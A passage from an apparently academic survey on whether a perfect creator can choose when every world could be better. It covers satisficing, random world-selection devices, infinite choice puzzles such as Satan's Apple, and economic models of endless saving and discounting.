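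In *Divine Unsurpassability*, Kraay (2007) replies that what creatures freely do is not part of what God produces, roughly as children's free actions are not part of what their parents produced in having them. God is responsible for the world as it was before there were free creatures, and for introducing them. Rowe's argument needs only the claim that this contribution could have been better. Similarly, the friend with cerebral palsy is excused because the wind took the money, but nobody would excuse him for having put only £10 in the bag. Two years earlier, Kraay had mentioned the same reply and doubted that anyone could defend it, but his later view seems right.

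Kraay then tries to repair the objection by suggesting that God may leave some goods for creatures to bring about, so that God's own contribution could have been better without God's action being better. He answers that this covers only some of the goods in a world, since God could still have made more happy creatures or more beautiful things. To succeed, Leftow would need a limit on the improvements God can make alone.

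Leftow also argues that some improvements to a world would not make its creator more generous. Suppose two worlds have no conscious beings, and one has an extra grain of sand on a beach. If a grain of sand is a good thing, that world is slightly better. But nobody receives the grain, so the creator who adds it is no more generous than the one who leaves it out. Similarly, if two painters each destroy a finished canvas before anyone sees it, the one who painted the better picture is not a better person for having done so.

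This is convincing for sand and unseen pictures, but the usual arguments for the no-best-world thesis are about happiness. It is debatable whether creating a happy person does that person a favour, but making someone happier surely does. If happiness has no upper limit, as Schlesinger thought, God could always have been kinder to the same people, and Leftow's point about generosity does not help.

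### Susan and the Devil's offer

Van Inwagen restates Rowe's principle to allow for chance and free will. He supposes that God can choose a group of possible worlds and leave open which of them becomes actual. If the things God creates would be worth 50, 70 or 90, depending on which world becomes actual, God has guaranteed a value of at least 50. The revised principle is that if an all-knowing being guarantees a certain degree of goodness when it could have guaranteed a higher one, there could be a morally better being. Van Inwagen counts only the value of created things because he doubts that one possible world is better than another when a supremely good God exists in all of them.

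This version avoids Leftow's objection, since God controls the minimum even if God does not control the result. Van Inwagen still sees no reason to believe it. If someone said that God cannot do less good than God is able to, he would point to the case where every good state of affairs has a better one. He would suggest limiting the claim to cases where God can do something unsurpassably good.

Van Inwagen's main example is about Susan, whose friends and relations call her a perfect mother. They concede that she sings off key and speaks poor French, but they think nobody could be a better mother. The Devil invites her to pick any probability greater than zero, and promises that her son will have that probability of coming to a bad end. If Susan picks one in a million, she could have picked one in two million, and so on for any other probability. So whatever she picks, she cannot be a perfect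 mother if a perfect mother would never knowingly leave her children at a risk she could have reduced without any sacrifice. Van Inwagen thinks the availability of a smaller number obviously has nothing to do with how good a mother she is.

Van Inwagen changes the story to meet a possible objection, that below a certain point the differences in risk no longer matter. Nobody is noticeably better off when a risk of one in a trillion becomes one in two trillion, while a better world is by definition better. In the new version, the Devil has kept a record of every large number he has heard anyone mention, and he has just multiplied the son's risk by the largest of them, N. Susan may name any finite number, and he will divide the risk by it. If the risk was one in 10,000 and N is 1,000, the risk is now one in ten, and naming a million would reduce it to one in ten million. But Susan does not know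 what N is, so she cannot tell whether any number is large enough to make the danger negligible. Whatever number she names, it would have been better to name a larger one.

Van Inwagen argues that whether Susan is a perfect mother depends only on her intrinsic properties (what she is like in herself), while the lack of a best number is a fact about her relation to her options. Likewise, he says, whether God is morally perfect depends on what God is like, not on whether the degrees of goodness God can guarantee have a maximum.

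He seems right that the mere existence of a better option does not make the chooser imperfect. If Susan was a perfect mother before the Devil arrived, his offer alone can't have made her a worse one. But her choice does reflect her character. A mother who picked a nine in ten chance of disaster from the same endless range of options would not be perfect. So the example doesn't show that people's choices reveal nothing about them when there is no best option.

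Rowe's defenders can build on this by adding a second mother, Joan. Susan names a million, while Joan names a number a million digits long. If Joan went on longer because she cared more about her son, the difference between them is intrinsic, and Joan is the better mother. We might excuse Susan because people get tired and have limited imaginations, but an all-powerful and all-knowing creator has no such excuse. On this view, nobody in Susan's position could be a perfect mother, however well we think of her.

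But Joan may not have to care more. Zimmerman (2018), in *Ever Better Situations and the Failure of Expression Principles*, argues that Rowe relies on a general assumption that, at least in ideal circumstances, an agent's degree of goodness must show perfectly in the goodness of the outcomes the agent chooses. Zimmerman compares this assumption with similar principles about certainty and desire, and concludes that we should expect all of them to fail for anyone who can face infinitely many options.

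A bet shows how such a principle might fail for certainty. Suppose two people are both completely certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and each may bet any finite sum on it and win the same amount. One bets a thousand pounds and the other a million, though either could have bet more. If certainty had to show perfectly in the size of the bet, neither would be completely certain, and nobody else could be either. But people can be completely certain that 2 + 2 = 4. The sensible conclusion is that no finite bet fully expresses certainty, and that the person who bet a million need not be more certain than the other.

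Certainty has a natural maximum, but Rowe's defenders can ask why goodness should have one too. The comparison does not prove that goodness has a maximum, but it shows how an agent could have a quality to the highest degree even though none of the agent's available choices fully expresses it. Rowe therefore cannot treat his principle as obvious. The argument from standards depends on the same link between an agent's choices and character.

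Believers who still agree with Joan could give up the claim that God is unsurpassable. Kraay suggests they say instead that God is essentially unsurpassed, meaning that in every possible world no other being is better than God. God would have as much power and knowledge as possible, since these have a maximum, but might be better in some possible worlds than in others. Leftow suggests that God could be morally perfect in two worlds and still be morally better in one of them. Many believers would find Kraay's proposal too great a concession. Leftow reports that Philip Quinn, who also gave up the idea of a perfect being, called his position "pretty-impressive-being theism".

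### When every choice could have been better

In a 2006 paper, Langtry considers whether "you could have done better" implies a fault when it is true of every choice. His test case has nothing to do with whether a perfect being is possible, so Kraay's charge against his earlier argument does not apply. A superior being offers to extend your life by any finite number of good days, and you choose the number. Whatever you choose, one more day would be better. You should surely name some number rather than walk away. But every number would be ruled out if naming a larger one were always more rational and you therefore should not name the smaller one.

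Langtry argues that a theory of rational choice should not advise against every option while also advising you to take one. It should advise against an option if it ranks another as more rational. It should also advise you to name some number of days, because doing so is plainly better than refusing. If naming the next number up were always more rational, the theory would advise against every number while still advising you to name one. So there must be at least one number for which naming the next one up is not more rational, even though the extra day would make you better off. Langtry makes the same argument about a guardian who names the number of days for a child, where the question is about morality instead of self-interest.

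Someone on Rowe's side can reject the demand that a theory rule out an option whenever another is more rational. Perhaps each number is a more rational choice than the one before it, and beyond that the theory implies only that any large number is better than walking away. This position is consistent, but it means that whatever number you name, you could have acted more rationally. A perfect being could not accept that, though human beings can, since they are not perfectly rational anyway.

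Langtry also considers two creators, Alice and Beryl, who both resolve to choose generously, though Beryl has a more demanding idea of what generosity requires. If this makes her morally better than Alice, then someone with a still more demanding idea would be better than Beryl, and so on without end. Langtry doubts that more demanding standards always mark a better character. Even if they did, he says, a theory should not imply that people ought to reject every available standard when they need to hold one. His doubt about character is the more persuasive answer, because a person who thinks a million good years is a stingy gift is not obviously kinder than one who thinks it generous.

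He then raises a problem for Rowe using a case in which some series of worlds have a best member, others contain better and better worlds without end, and worlds in different series are incomparable. Rowe would allow a perfect being to create the best world in one series but not any world in an endless one, even though neither world is better than the other. A rule that simply says to get the best results cannot explain that difference.

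Rubio's *God Meets Satan's Apple* treats creation as a choice among options that are all dominated, including creating nothing. An option is dominated if some other option is sure to do at least as well and can do better. Avoiding dominated options is normally good advice, but here it rules out everything. William Wainwright drew a more sweeping conclusion, that "a type of complaint which is always in place is never in place." This may be too strong, because a complaint can be true of everyone. But a complaint that applies equally to every option gives nobody a reason to pick one over another. Someone who accepts the superior being's offer and asks for one extra day has chosen foolishly, unlike someone who asks for a million years. Both could have asked for more, so asking for one day must be foolish for some other reason, such as that it gives up nearly all of the offer's value.

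## Choosing a good enough option when none is best

Someone who asks the superior being for a million good years, when she could have had more for nothing, seems to be satisficing. Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a threshold of "good enough" instead of seeking the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people decide when they can't examine every option. A woman selling her house might accept the first offer above £300,000, even though someone else might pay £310,000, because finding that buyer could take months.

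Stopping a costly search is not very controversial, because a seller who stops looking for a better offer is still doing as well as she can once we count the cost of looking. If another month on the market would cost her £2,000 and raise the price by £1,000 on average, selling now is her best option. Turning down an improvement that requires no sacrifice is much harder to defend.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended choosing a good enough option in the 1980s. In one of his examples, an office worker who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free snack from the fridge by her desk. She doesn't take one because she feels fine as she is, not because she is worried about her weight or her teeth. Slote thinks this is moderation and sees nothing irrational in it. He also applied the idea to morality, so that an act could be right if its results were good enough, even when another act would have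 had better results.

### Choosing the worse for no reason

The standard objection to satisficing is that it permits people to make things worse for no reason. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the theory and argues that each lets an agent bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose saving eight out of ten swimmers is good enough, and a lifeboat is already on course to reach all ten. The theory would then permit the pilot to change course so that the boat reaches only eight, even though this benefits nobody. Some satisficers say that people may do less than the best only to spare themselves a sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

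*Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell 2019) proposes a version of satisficing that limits how much willpower morality can demand of people, and requires them to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. The pilot's change of course would then be wrong, because leaving the boat alone takes no extra effort. Slater rejects this version too, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*.

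Bradley's objection is convincing when a best option exists. The pilot could have let the boat save everyone, and nobody could then have accused her of passing up something better. When options improve without end, anyone who chooses must pass up something better, so doing this is no longer a sign of perversity or carelessness.

Part of the objection still holds, though. If a world worth 1,000 were about to exist and a creator replaced it with one worth 900 for no reason, he would be just like the pilot. When no option is best, people are excused for taking less than they could have had, but not for taking as little as they like.

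### Jove's device

In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) use a story about a creator who settles for a good enough world to argue against Rowe's principle that whoever creates an improvable world could be morally better. Their creator, Jove, is all-powerful and all-knowing. He decides out of goodness to create something, and sees that for every world there is a better one. He sorts the worlds into two groups. Those on his left contain some lives not worth living or some horrors that serve no greater good, and the rest are on his right. Readers may substitute their own criteria.

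Jove numbers the worlds on his right in order of goodness, with the worst as no. 1. He then builds a device that picks a number at random and produces the corresponding world. He presses its button, and it produces world no. 777.

The Howard-Snyders test whether anyone could be morally better than Jove by imagining other all-powerful beings in his position. One of them creates nothing. He has still chosen a world, one that contains only himself, and it has much less to recommend it than the worlds on Jove's right. Another, Juno, builds an exact copy of Jove's device and gets world no. 999. She is no better than Jove, only luckier, like the giver in Leftow's example whose money did not blow away.

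The most important rival is Thor, who creates world no. 888 deliberately, without a device. His world is better than Jove's, but this alone can't make him better than Jove. Jove and Juno are equally good, so if Thor were better than Jove, he would also be better than Juno, who made a better world than he did. Any superiority must therefore lie in Thor's reasons. Perhaps he rejected no. 777 on the principle that one should never create a world when a better one is available, but that principle counts equally against no. 888 and every other world. Or perhaps he likes the waterfalls and jagged peaks in no. 888, but that preference doesn't make him more rational than Jove.

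The Howard-Snyders eventually admit that Jove does not need the device. He could have picked no. 777 himself, and they think this would not have reflected badly on him either. If so, Jove escapes criticism mostly because he sorted the worlds first. Yu (2014), in *The Creation of a Surpassable World*, shows why the sorting matters. Suppose Jove had excluded only worlds without sentient, rational beings. The device might then have produced a world whose inhabitants suffered so much that they preferred death. Jove would have had no more control over the number than before, but we would surely blame him for taking the risk.

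### Thor's higher standard

Rowe replied that Thor is better than Jove because Thor has a higher standard. Jove would settle for any world from no. 1 upwards, while Thor would not accept no. 777 when he could do better. In *Can God be Free?*, Rowe (2002) retells the story so that Thor also uses a random device, which picks no. 888 from the worlds left after he rejects nos. 1 to 800. The two creators now differ only in the lowest world they would accept, and Rowe takes Thor's higher minimum as a reason to think him the better being.

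In an earlier exchange, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, asked why Thor draws his line where he does. His reason can't be frivolous, such as a fondness for the number, and it can't be one Jove has already used in his sorting. It also can't be a reason to go higher still, such as "there are better worlds". If only a finite number of reasons pass these tests, we can suppose Jove already acts on the most demanding one, and then Thor can't outdo him. If Thor has no reason at all, his line is as arbitrary as Jove's number.

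Rowe answers that the two could follow the same rules. Neither creates a world that isn't good, or a good world that falls below his own standard of acceptability when he can create a better one. They differ only in that Thor judges fewer worlds acceptable. Rowe compares this with his own shopping. He never buys Jonathan apples when the tastier Galas are available, but he would buy Jonathans if there were no Galas.

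Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, agrees with Rowe that the story of Jove fails but disagrees with this argument. The shared rule obscures what is in dispute, because "what one judges acceptable" covers more worlds for Jove than for Thor. Rowe's apple example doesn't help either. He can stop at Galas because he isn't in a shop where every variety has a tastier alternative. In that shop, anyone who refuses Jonathans because Galas taste better should refuse Galas too.

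Kraay argues that thresholds lead to a regress. A creator could divide the worlds at infinitely many points. Kraay thinks that anyone who believes in ever better worlds should also expect ever better ways of dividing them, so whatever threshold Jove uses, another creator could use a higher one. Yu adds that Jove can't escape the regress by choosing a threshold at random. He would have to decide which thresholds were acceptable before he could number them, and for that he would need another threshold.

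Yu also argues that anyone who accepts the no-best-world thesis has to accept this regress. Criteria for sorting worlds rely on the same goods that make worlds better, such as happiness, and these goods come in degrees. A defender of Jove might base the highest criterion on a good that a world either has or lacks. But Yu thinks we could then use the same good to rank the worlds, and a world that had it might be unsurpassable.

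A criterion can be as strict as possible even if no world that satisfies it is the best. For example, every world in an endless series of better and better worlds might be free of pointless suffering. They would all satisfy this criterion completely, but some would still be better than others because they contained more happy people.

Kraay and Yu can still say that a creator could always demand more, such as a population of at least one million, or at least two million. But a higher minimum is a better standard only if there is a reason for it, and any reason to require two million people instead of one million seems to be an equally good reason to require three million. The Howard-Snyders' demand for a reason is therefore a good reply to the regress, provided that Jove has a reason for his own minimum.

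Edward Wierenga defended Jove differently, by suggesting that there may be no least acceptable world. There might be no shortest acceptable lifespan, for example, and no minimum acceptable amount of pleasure. Kraay pictures the acceptable worlds as approaching a boundary without reaching it, as the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on approach zero. Infinitely many acceptable worlds would then lie below Jove's line as well as below Thor's, and Wierenga concludes that neither line is nobler. Kraay answers that if both lines are equally baseless, it is doubtful whether Jove is unsurpassable.

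### Why no random device is best

In *Can God Choose a World at Random?* (2008), Kraay sets the sorting aside and finds another regress in the choice of randomizing device. A second device could run Jove's, add 1 to the number and produce that world instead. When Jove's device gives 777, the new one gives 778. Its output is just as random, and the resulting world is always better. Another device could add 2, another 3, and so on, so there is no best device. Jove could choose a device at random, but he would need a further device to do so. Kraay concludes that a creator could defensibly choose at random only if exactly one device were available, which he finds extremely implausible.

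A related difficulty is that "at random" suggests a fair lottery, in which every world has the same chance, but the standard rules of probability don't allow such a lottery over all the whole numbers. The device is certain to give some number, so the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose each number has the same probability p. If p is greater than zero, the total is more than 1. With p = 1/1,000, for example, the first 1,001 numbers alone would have a total probability of 1.001. If p is zero, the total is zero.

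The argument for p = 0 relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of getting any one of an endless list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. A lottery that obeys this rule has to favour some worlds over others. It could give no. 1 a probability of 1/2, no. 2 a probability of 1/4, no. 3 a probability of 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. The chance of a world above no. 10 would then be only 1 in 1,024. Other lotteries make higher-numbered worlds more likely, but each has some number that the result has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. So in designing his device, Jove decides roughly how good a world to aim for, which is the decision he hoped to leave to chance.

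Even a lottery with an infinite average value is not the best one. Suppose world n is worth n, and a lottery gives world 2 with probability 1/2, world 4 with probability 1/4, world 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the average (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4 and so on), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the average is infinite. But choosing the world numbered one higher than whatever the lottery gives would guarantee a better world.

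Jove could have a fair lottery if he gave up countable additivity. Every number would then have a probability of zero, or an infinitesimal one, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Jeremy Gwiazda, whose argument Yu reports, holds that Jove has only an infinitesimal probability of getting 888 or less. Jove is then almost certain to get a higher number than Thor, so Gwiazda concludes that Jove is better than Thor.

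But if Jove is almost certain to beat Thor, he is also almost certain to beat his own result by pressing the button again. Suppose that 777 comes up. Only 777 numbers are that low, and infinitely many are higher, so a second press would almost certainly produce a better world. The same would be true after every later press, so Jove would always have an excellent reason to ignore a fair device's result and try again.

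Unlike Kraay, the Howard-Snyders think Jove can stop a regress of devices by picking one arbitrarily, since he has to pick one to avoid a world without creatures. They therefore conclude that he could have picked a world in the same way. Kraay doubts this too, because arbitrary picking may just be another random procedure. If it isn't, he suspects that a being who chose a world this way would not seem unsurpassable.

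Kraay has shown that Jove's procedure for choosing a world could have been better, since a device that adds 1 would improve on the one he used. It is less clear that Kraay has shown anything wrong with Jove. Everyone in the debate already agreed that Jove's world could have been better, and his procedure is improvable in the same way. To conclude that Jove himself could have been better, we still need a link between the results a creator aims for and the creator's character.

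### Wanting more but taking less

Chris Tucker thinks choices like these are not satisficing. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, quotes the definitions from Tucker's 2016 paper. A satisficer aims at a certain amount of some good, purely for its own sake, and does not aim to get as much as possible. In what Tucker calls motivated submaximization, someone does aim to get as much as possible but takes less because of a competing reason.

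The house seller is not a satisficer by this definition, because she would like a higher price but also wants to save time. Someone who chooses what is best for her family over what would do the most good overall also has a competing reason, her special connection to them. Even Slote's office worker might have one, if not needing a snack counts as a reason not to have one. The lifeboat pilot has no competing reason, which is why her choice seems so much worse.

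Tucker suggests that the lack of a best option is itself the competing reason. In his example, a genie makes much the same offer as Langtry's superior being, but with levels of welfare instead of days. You want as much welfare as you can get, but because there is no highest level, you may reasonably pick a very high one. A creator might choose a very good world in the same way.

Kraay agrees that people often have good reasons to accept less than the maximum, but he doubts that this helps defend a perfect being. An all-knowing creator would know there is no maximum, so it is odd to say that such a creator aims for one. On Tucker's own account, a competing reason should also be independent of the good it competes with, but the lack of a best world is a fact about how good worlds are.

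Kraay's main objection is the one he made to Langtry and Morris, that the argument assumes what Rowe denies. A reason competes in Tucker's sense only if it justifies taking less, and the dispute is about whether the lack of a best world justifies a perfect being in doing so. The genie case does not settle this, because some philosophers think that no choice is permissible there, and a perfect being may have to meet a higher standard than a human does. Kraay also distinguishes what is merely permissible from what is perfectly rational or perfectly moral.

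These are good objections to Tucker's idea as a defence of God, but they do little to show that a person who accepts the genie's offer has chosen badly. Kraay also points out that a person can decline the offer, while God has to make some world actual, even if only by creating nothing. If anything, this seems to help God, since it is hard to criticise someone who cannot decline for choosing an improvable option.

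A more practical weakness is that the lack of a best option gives people a reason to stop at some point, but no reason to choose one point over another. The effort of choosing may not help much with this either, because the second it takes to write another digit is trivial compared with making the number about ten times bigger.

### What could fix the threshold?

In a 2008 book, Langtry suggested that a world is good enough if it is not disappointing by the values we use to rank worlds and is abundantly better than worlds that only just avoid being disappointing. Kraay remarks that this definition is not very substantive. It is also hard to apply to an endless series, because a world worth a million looks disappointing next to one worth a trillion. A threshold should therefore depend on what a world is like, not on how it compares with the other available worlds.

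One such threshold comes from what a creator owes to creatures. Robert Adams argued that people who never exist can't have rights, so nobody wrongs them by not creating a better world they would have lived in. He also argued that a creator would not wrong the people who do exist, or be unkind to them, if none of them would have existed in the best world, none had a life so miserable that it would have been better never to have existed, and all were at least as happy as they could have been in any other world. This standard isn't arbitrary, because a creator can't wrong fewer than zero people.

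Adams assumed for the sake of argument that there is a best world. If there is none because happiness has no upper limit, then everyone could always have been happier, and no world with people in it meets his last condition. One of the Howard-Snyders' proposed criteria, that every life be as happy and fulfilled as possible, fails for the same reason. A right to a decent life, instead of the happiest possible one, could still set a threshold, but someone would then have to say how good a decent life is.

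A more definite requirement is that a world contain no pointless suffering, meaning suffering that serves no greater good. A creator who has prevented all of it can't prevent any more, so no rival can apply a stricter version of the test. But the requirement would be far too demanding for people choosing among futures, since any large future they could bring about would presumably contain some pointless suffering. Their test would have to allow some, which would bring back the problem of where to draw the line.

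Another natural boundary lies between lives that are worth living and lives that are not. Whether a life is worth living depends on how it goes for the person living it, not on what other worlds are available. Requiring every life to be worth living is less strict than banning pointless suffering, because a life can contain pointless suffering and still have enough joy to be well worth living. But this requirement has odd results. It would rule out a future with a trillion wonderful lives and one life not quite worth living, and allow a future with ten people whose lives were barely worth living.

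These tests work better as minimum requirements than as a full account of what is good enough. Jove's world no. 1 has no pointless horrors, and every life there is worth living. It would still have been a poor choice when he could have created no. 777 just as easily. Yet Jove's device could have selected no. 1.

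## Plans over endless time that can always be improved

Someone who picks once from an endless series of better options, as Jove did, will get less than she could have had. Someone who chooses over time can do much worse, because she may keep improving her plan and never get anything. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes John Pollock's 1983 example of a person who owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, whereas ordinary good wine eventually goes off. Whenever she drinks it, she would have had better wine by waiting longer, but if she always waits, she will never drink it.

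Suppose a woman has a bottle of wine, lives forever and doesn't mind waiting. The wine would give her 1 unit of pleasure if she drank it on day 1, 2 units on day 2, and so on. On every day, waiting until tomorrow is better than drinking it now. But if she waits every day, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is worse than drinking it on day 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a crueller case. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. That evening God offers him the same deal again, and he accepts again. This happens every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing. His mistake was to judge each deal without considering which later deals he would accept, since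 another day in Hell is worth it only if he eventually stops.

Pollock came to think that there is normally no best plan. *Against Optimality* gives the example of an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is slightly better. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better than that, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. Almost any plan with a limited purpose can be extended like this. Pollock suggests judging a new plan by whether it improves the agent's existing plans taken together, without asking whether a better one exists. This is sensible when improvements are hard to find, but the owner of the wine always knows of a better plan.

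### Satan's Apple

In the main example in Arntzenius and colleagues' paper, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take any of them. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, but taking any finite number has no bad consequences. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

Satan tells Eve to think about piece 1 on its own. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, so she might as well have piece 1 too. Either way, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

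Unlike the man in Purgatory, Eve did consider her other choices. Arntzenius and colleagues say that if she is choosing all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails because it relies on a rule that holds only for finite sets of options. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shirt and shoes. You should wear them, because some outfit is best and you could improve any outfit with other trousers by switching to the green ones. Eve has no best selection, because taking everything is worse than taking nothing, and she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. So although every piece is worth adding to whatever else she takes, it doesn't follow that she should take every piece.

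Arntzenius and colleagues think that when no option is best, there is no single answer to how many pieces she should take. They say that if someone could choose any finite lifespan, as in Langtry's example, and every year was worth as much as the last, we could only rank the choices. Asking for two years would be more rational than asking for one, and so on, without the end point Langtry argued for.

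Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, use the term "discontinuity at infinity" for cases where an infinite series of choices leads to a final result far worse than the results along the way would suggest. If Eve's first piece is half the apple, her second a quarter and so on, each piece she takes brings her closer to having the whole apple in the Garden, but taking them all leaves her with the whole apple outside it. Bartha and colleagues point out that people in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together leave them worse off. Normally that happens only to people with inconsistent preferences, such as circular ones, but Eve's preferences seem reasonable.

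### Sticking to a plan

Eve might instead have to decide about one piece at a time, faster and faster, deciding about all of them within an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues propose that she bind herself to a plan, such as taking the first million pieces and no more. There is still no best plan, because she could always have bound herself to take one more piece, but she gets plenty of apple and stays in the Garden.

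If Eve can't bind herself, what she should do now depends on how it will affect her later choices. If taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse. But if she is sure that her choice won't influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. Resolving to stop after a million pieces would not help, because she would then have a good reason to take one more.

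To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The advisers all do their best for Eve, and she still loses the Garden. On this view, Eve lacks the power to bind herself, which is not a failure of rationality.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule in this way when it leads people to disaster only because they can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues can reply that people make decisions one at a time, and if each decision is rational, there is nothing left to criticise. That is a good defence of the advisers, who are separate people, but it is less convincing for Eve, who can see from the start where her reasoning will lead.

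Binding won't save Eve if it leaves even a tiny chance of lapsing at each piece, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. Suppose she resolves to stop after a million pieces, but has an independent one in ten million chance of taking each later piece anyway. Over infinitely many pieces, she will almost certainly lapse infinitely often. The owner of the wine, by contrast, only has to stop waiting once. If she has a one in a million chance each day of drinking the wine on impulse, she will almost certainly drink it eventually, after a million days on average.

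Satisficing doesn't guarantee that she will ever drink it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why, using the example of people who can always produce more value by waiting. If producing a certain amount now is good enough, so is postponing, because more will be available later. A satisficer may therefore stop waiting on any day but never has to. The encyclopedia suggests judging whole strategies instead of single acts, which would allow "drink on day 1,000" but rule out "always wait".

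In *The Metaphysics of Perfect Beings*, Almeida (2008) similarly argues that perfect rationality can't always require taking the better option. He considers a perfectly rational creator who can either make a given world or exchange it for the next better one, without end. His conclusion seems right, since a creator who always exchanged would never create anything.

### Rules that forbid every option

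Rubio uses Satan's Apple in an argument about creation. He accepts that no rule should tell Eve to take every improvement, and relies on two weaker rules. The first forbids choosing the worst available option, unless it is the only one. The second forbids anything worse than a forbidden option. He adds that a perfect God cannot do anything forbidden, so any world that God may not create is impossible.

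Suppose that worlds have whole-number values without end in either direction, and that God may not create a world worth 5. The second rule then also forbids any world worth less than 5. All these worlds are therefore impossible, and the worst remaining world is worth 6. The first rule forbids that one, so it is impossible too, and the worst remaining world is worth 7. Repeating these steps rules out every world. Rubio proposes that believers can avoid this conclusion by holding that no norm of morality or rationality forbids God to create any world, however bad.

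Rubio credits David Black with another version, which uses the rule that removing options can't make an acceptable option unacceptable. This version is a problem for people as well as for God. If the owner of the wine had to drink it on day 100 or later, day 100 would be the worst option and so unacceptable. By the rule, it must also be unacceptable when she can choose any day or never drink. The same reasoning rules out every other day, and never drinking was already the worst option, so every option is unacceptable.

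We can't avoid this by exempting ourselves from all norms, so at least one of the rules must be wrong. The ban on the worst option is the easiest to doubt. Rubio defends it by saying that even the second-worst option has something in its favour, because it is better than another option. But adding a worse option doesn't make the previous worst one a better choice. Drinking a superb wine on the first day allowed may be reasonable, even though it is the worst option.

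### Saving for an endless future

Economists faced the same problem when they asked how much a country should save. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey added up enjoyment over an endless future. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyment for less merely because it came later, so he weighted all enjoyment equally. But the total could then be infinite under many different plans.

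Ramsey solved this by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up how far each plan falls short of it. If Bliss is 10 units a year, a plan that gives 8 in the first year, 9 in the second and 10 from then on has a total shortfall of 3. The best plan has the smallest total. Ramsey worked out that a country following it would always save an amount equal to the current shortfall divided by the enjoyment from spending one more pound. For example, if enjoyment is 2 units below Bliss and another £1,000 of spending would add 0.1, the country should save £20,000.

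This works only if some plan has a finite total shortfall. If the shortfall is 1 in the first year, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the yearly shortfall shrinks towards zero but the total is infinite. In *The Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (1962), Sukhamoy Chakravarty questioned whether planning over an endless future without discounting has a solution.

Tjalling Koopmans showed in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965) that whether a best plan exists can depend on ethics as well as technology. He studied a simple economy with a growing population, and compared plans with a path that keeps consumption per person at the highest level the economy can sustain. There is a best plan if planners give the average person's well-being the same weight at every date. They could also weight each date by the number of people alive, which counts everyone equally and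 may sound fairer, but then later dates count for more and more, and there is no best plan.

### Eating a cake slowly

David Gale's *On Optimal Development in a Multi-Sector Economy* (1967) includes a much simpler case, in which someone has one cake and endless time to eat it. The cake neither grows nor spoils. Suppose eating a share of size c in one period yields value c/(1+c). Each extra bite in the same period adds less value than the one before, so spreading the cake out yields more value in total.

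If she splits the cake equally over n periods, each share is 1/n and yields 1/(n+1), so the total is n/(n+1). Eating it all at once gives 0.5, nine periods give 0.9, and 99 periods give 0.99. The supremum is 1, but no plan reaches it, because any share c that she eats yields c/(1+c), which is less than c, and the shares can't add up to more than one cake. As n grows, each share shrinks towards zero, so the limit of these improving plans is to eat nothing, which is worth 0, just as the driver who waits until exactly 20 metres to brake loses everything.

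With a different value function, the total value has no upper limit. If a share of size c is worth √c, splitting the cake equally over n periods gives a total of n × √(1/n), which is √n. Nine periods give 3, a hundred give 10 and a million give 1,000. Whether the cake's total value is bounded therefore depends on how fast the value of a share falls as the share gets smaller.

### What discounting costs

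Discounting means giving value less weight the later it comes. If the owner of the wine takes 10% off for each day of delay, drinking on day t is worth t × 0.9^t. This rises until day 9, is the same on day 10 and falls after that, so days 9 and 10 are equally good and better than any other. But the discount has to outweigh the improvement for there to be a best day. If the wine got 20% better every day, waiting another day would multiply its discounted value by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and she should always wait.

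In the cake problem, discounting restores a best plan by making very late shares nearly worthless. Suppose again that a share of size c has value c/(1+c), and that each period counts for 19% less than the one before. The best plan is to eat about 0.45 of the cake in the first period, 0.31 in the second, 0.18 in the third and 0.06 in the fourth. If each period is a 25-year generation, this discount is less than 1% a year, yet every generation after the fourth gets nothing. If the value of a share were instead its square root, every generation would get something, but each share would be about a third smaller than the last.

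Discounting the future to get a best plan has a serious ethical drawback. At a discount of 1% a year, preventing one death now counts as much as preventing about 145 deaths 500 years from now. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that people who adopt discounting to avoid infinite totals also change how they rank finite options. He thinks adopting it is premature because better mathematics can compare infinite totals. But that mathematics wouldn't give the cake a best plan when a share c is worth c/(1+c), since all the totals are already finite.

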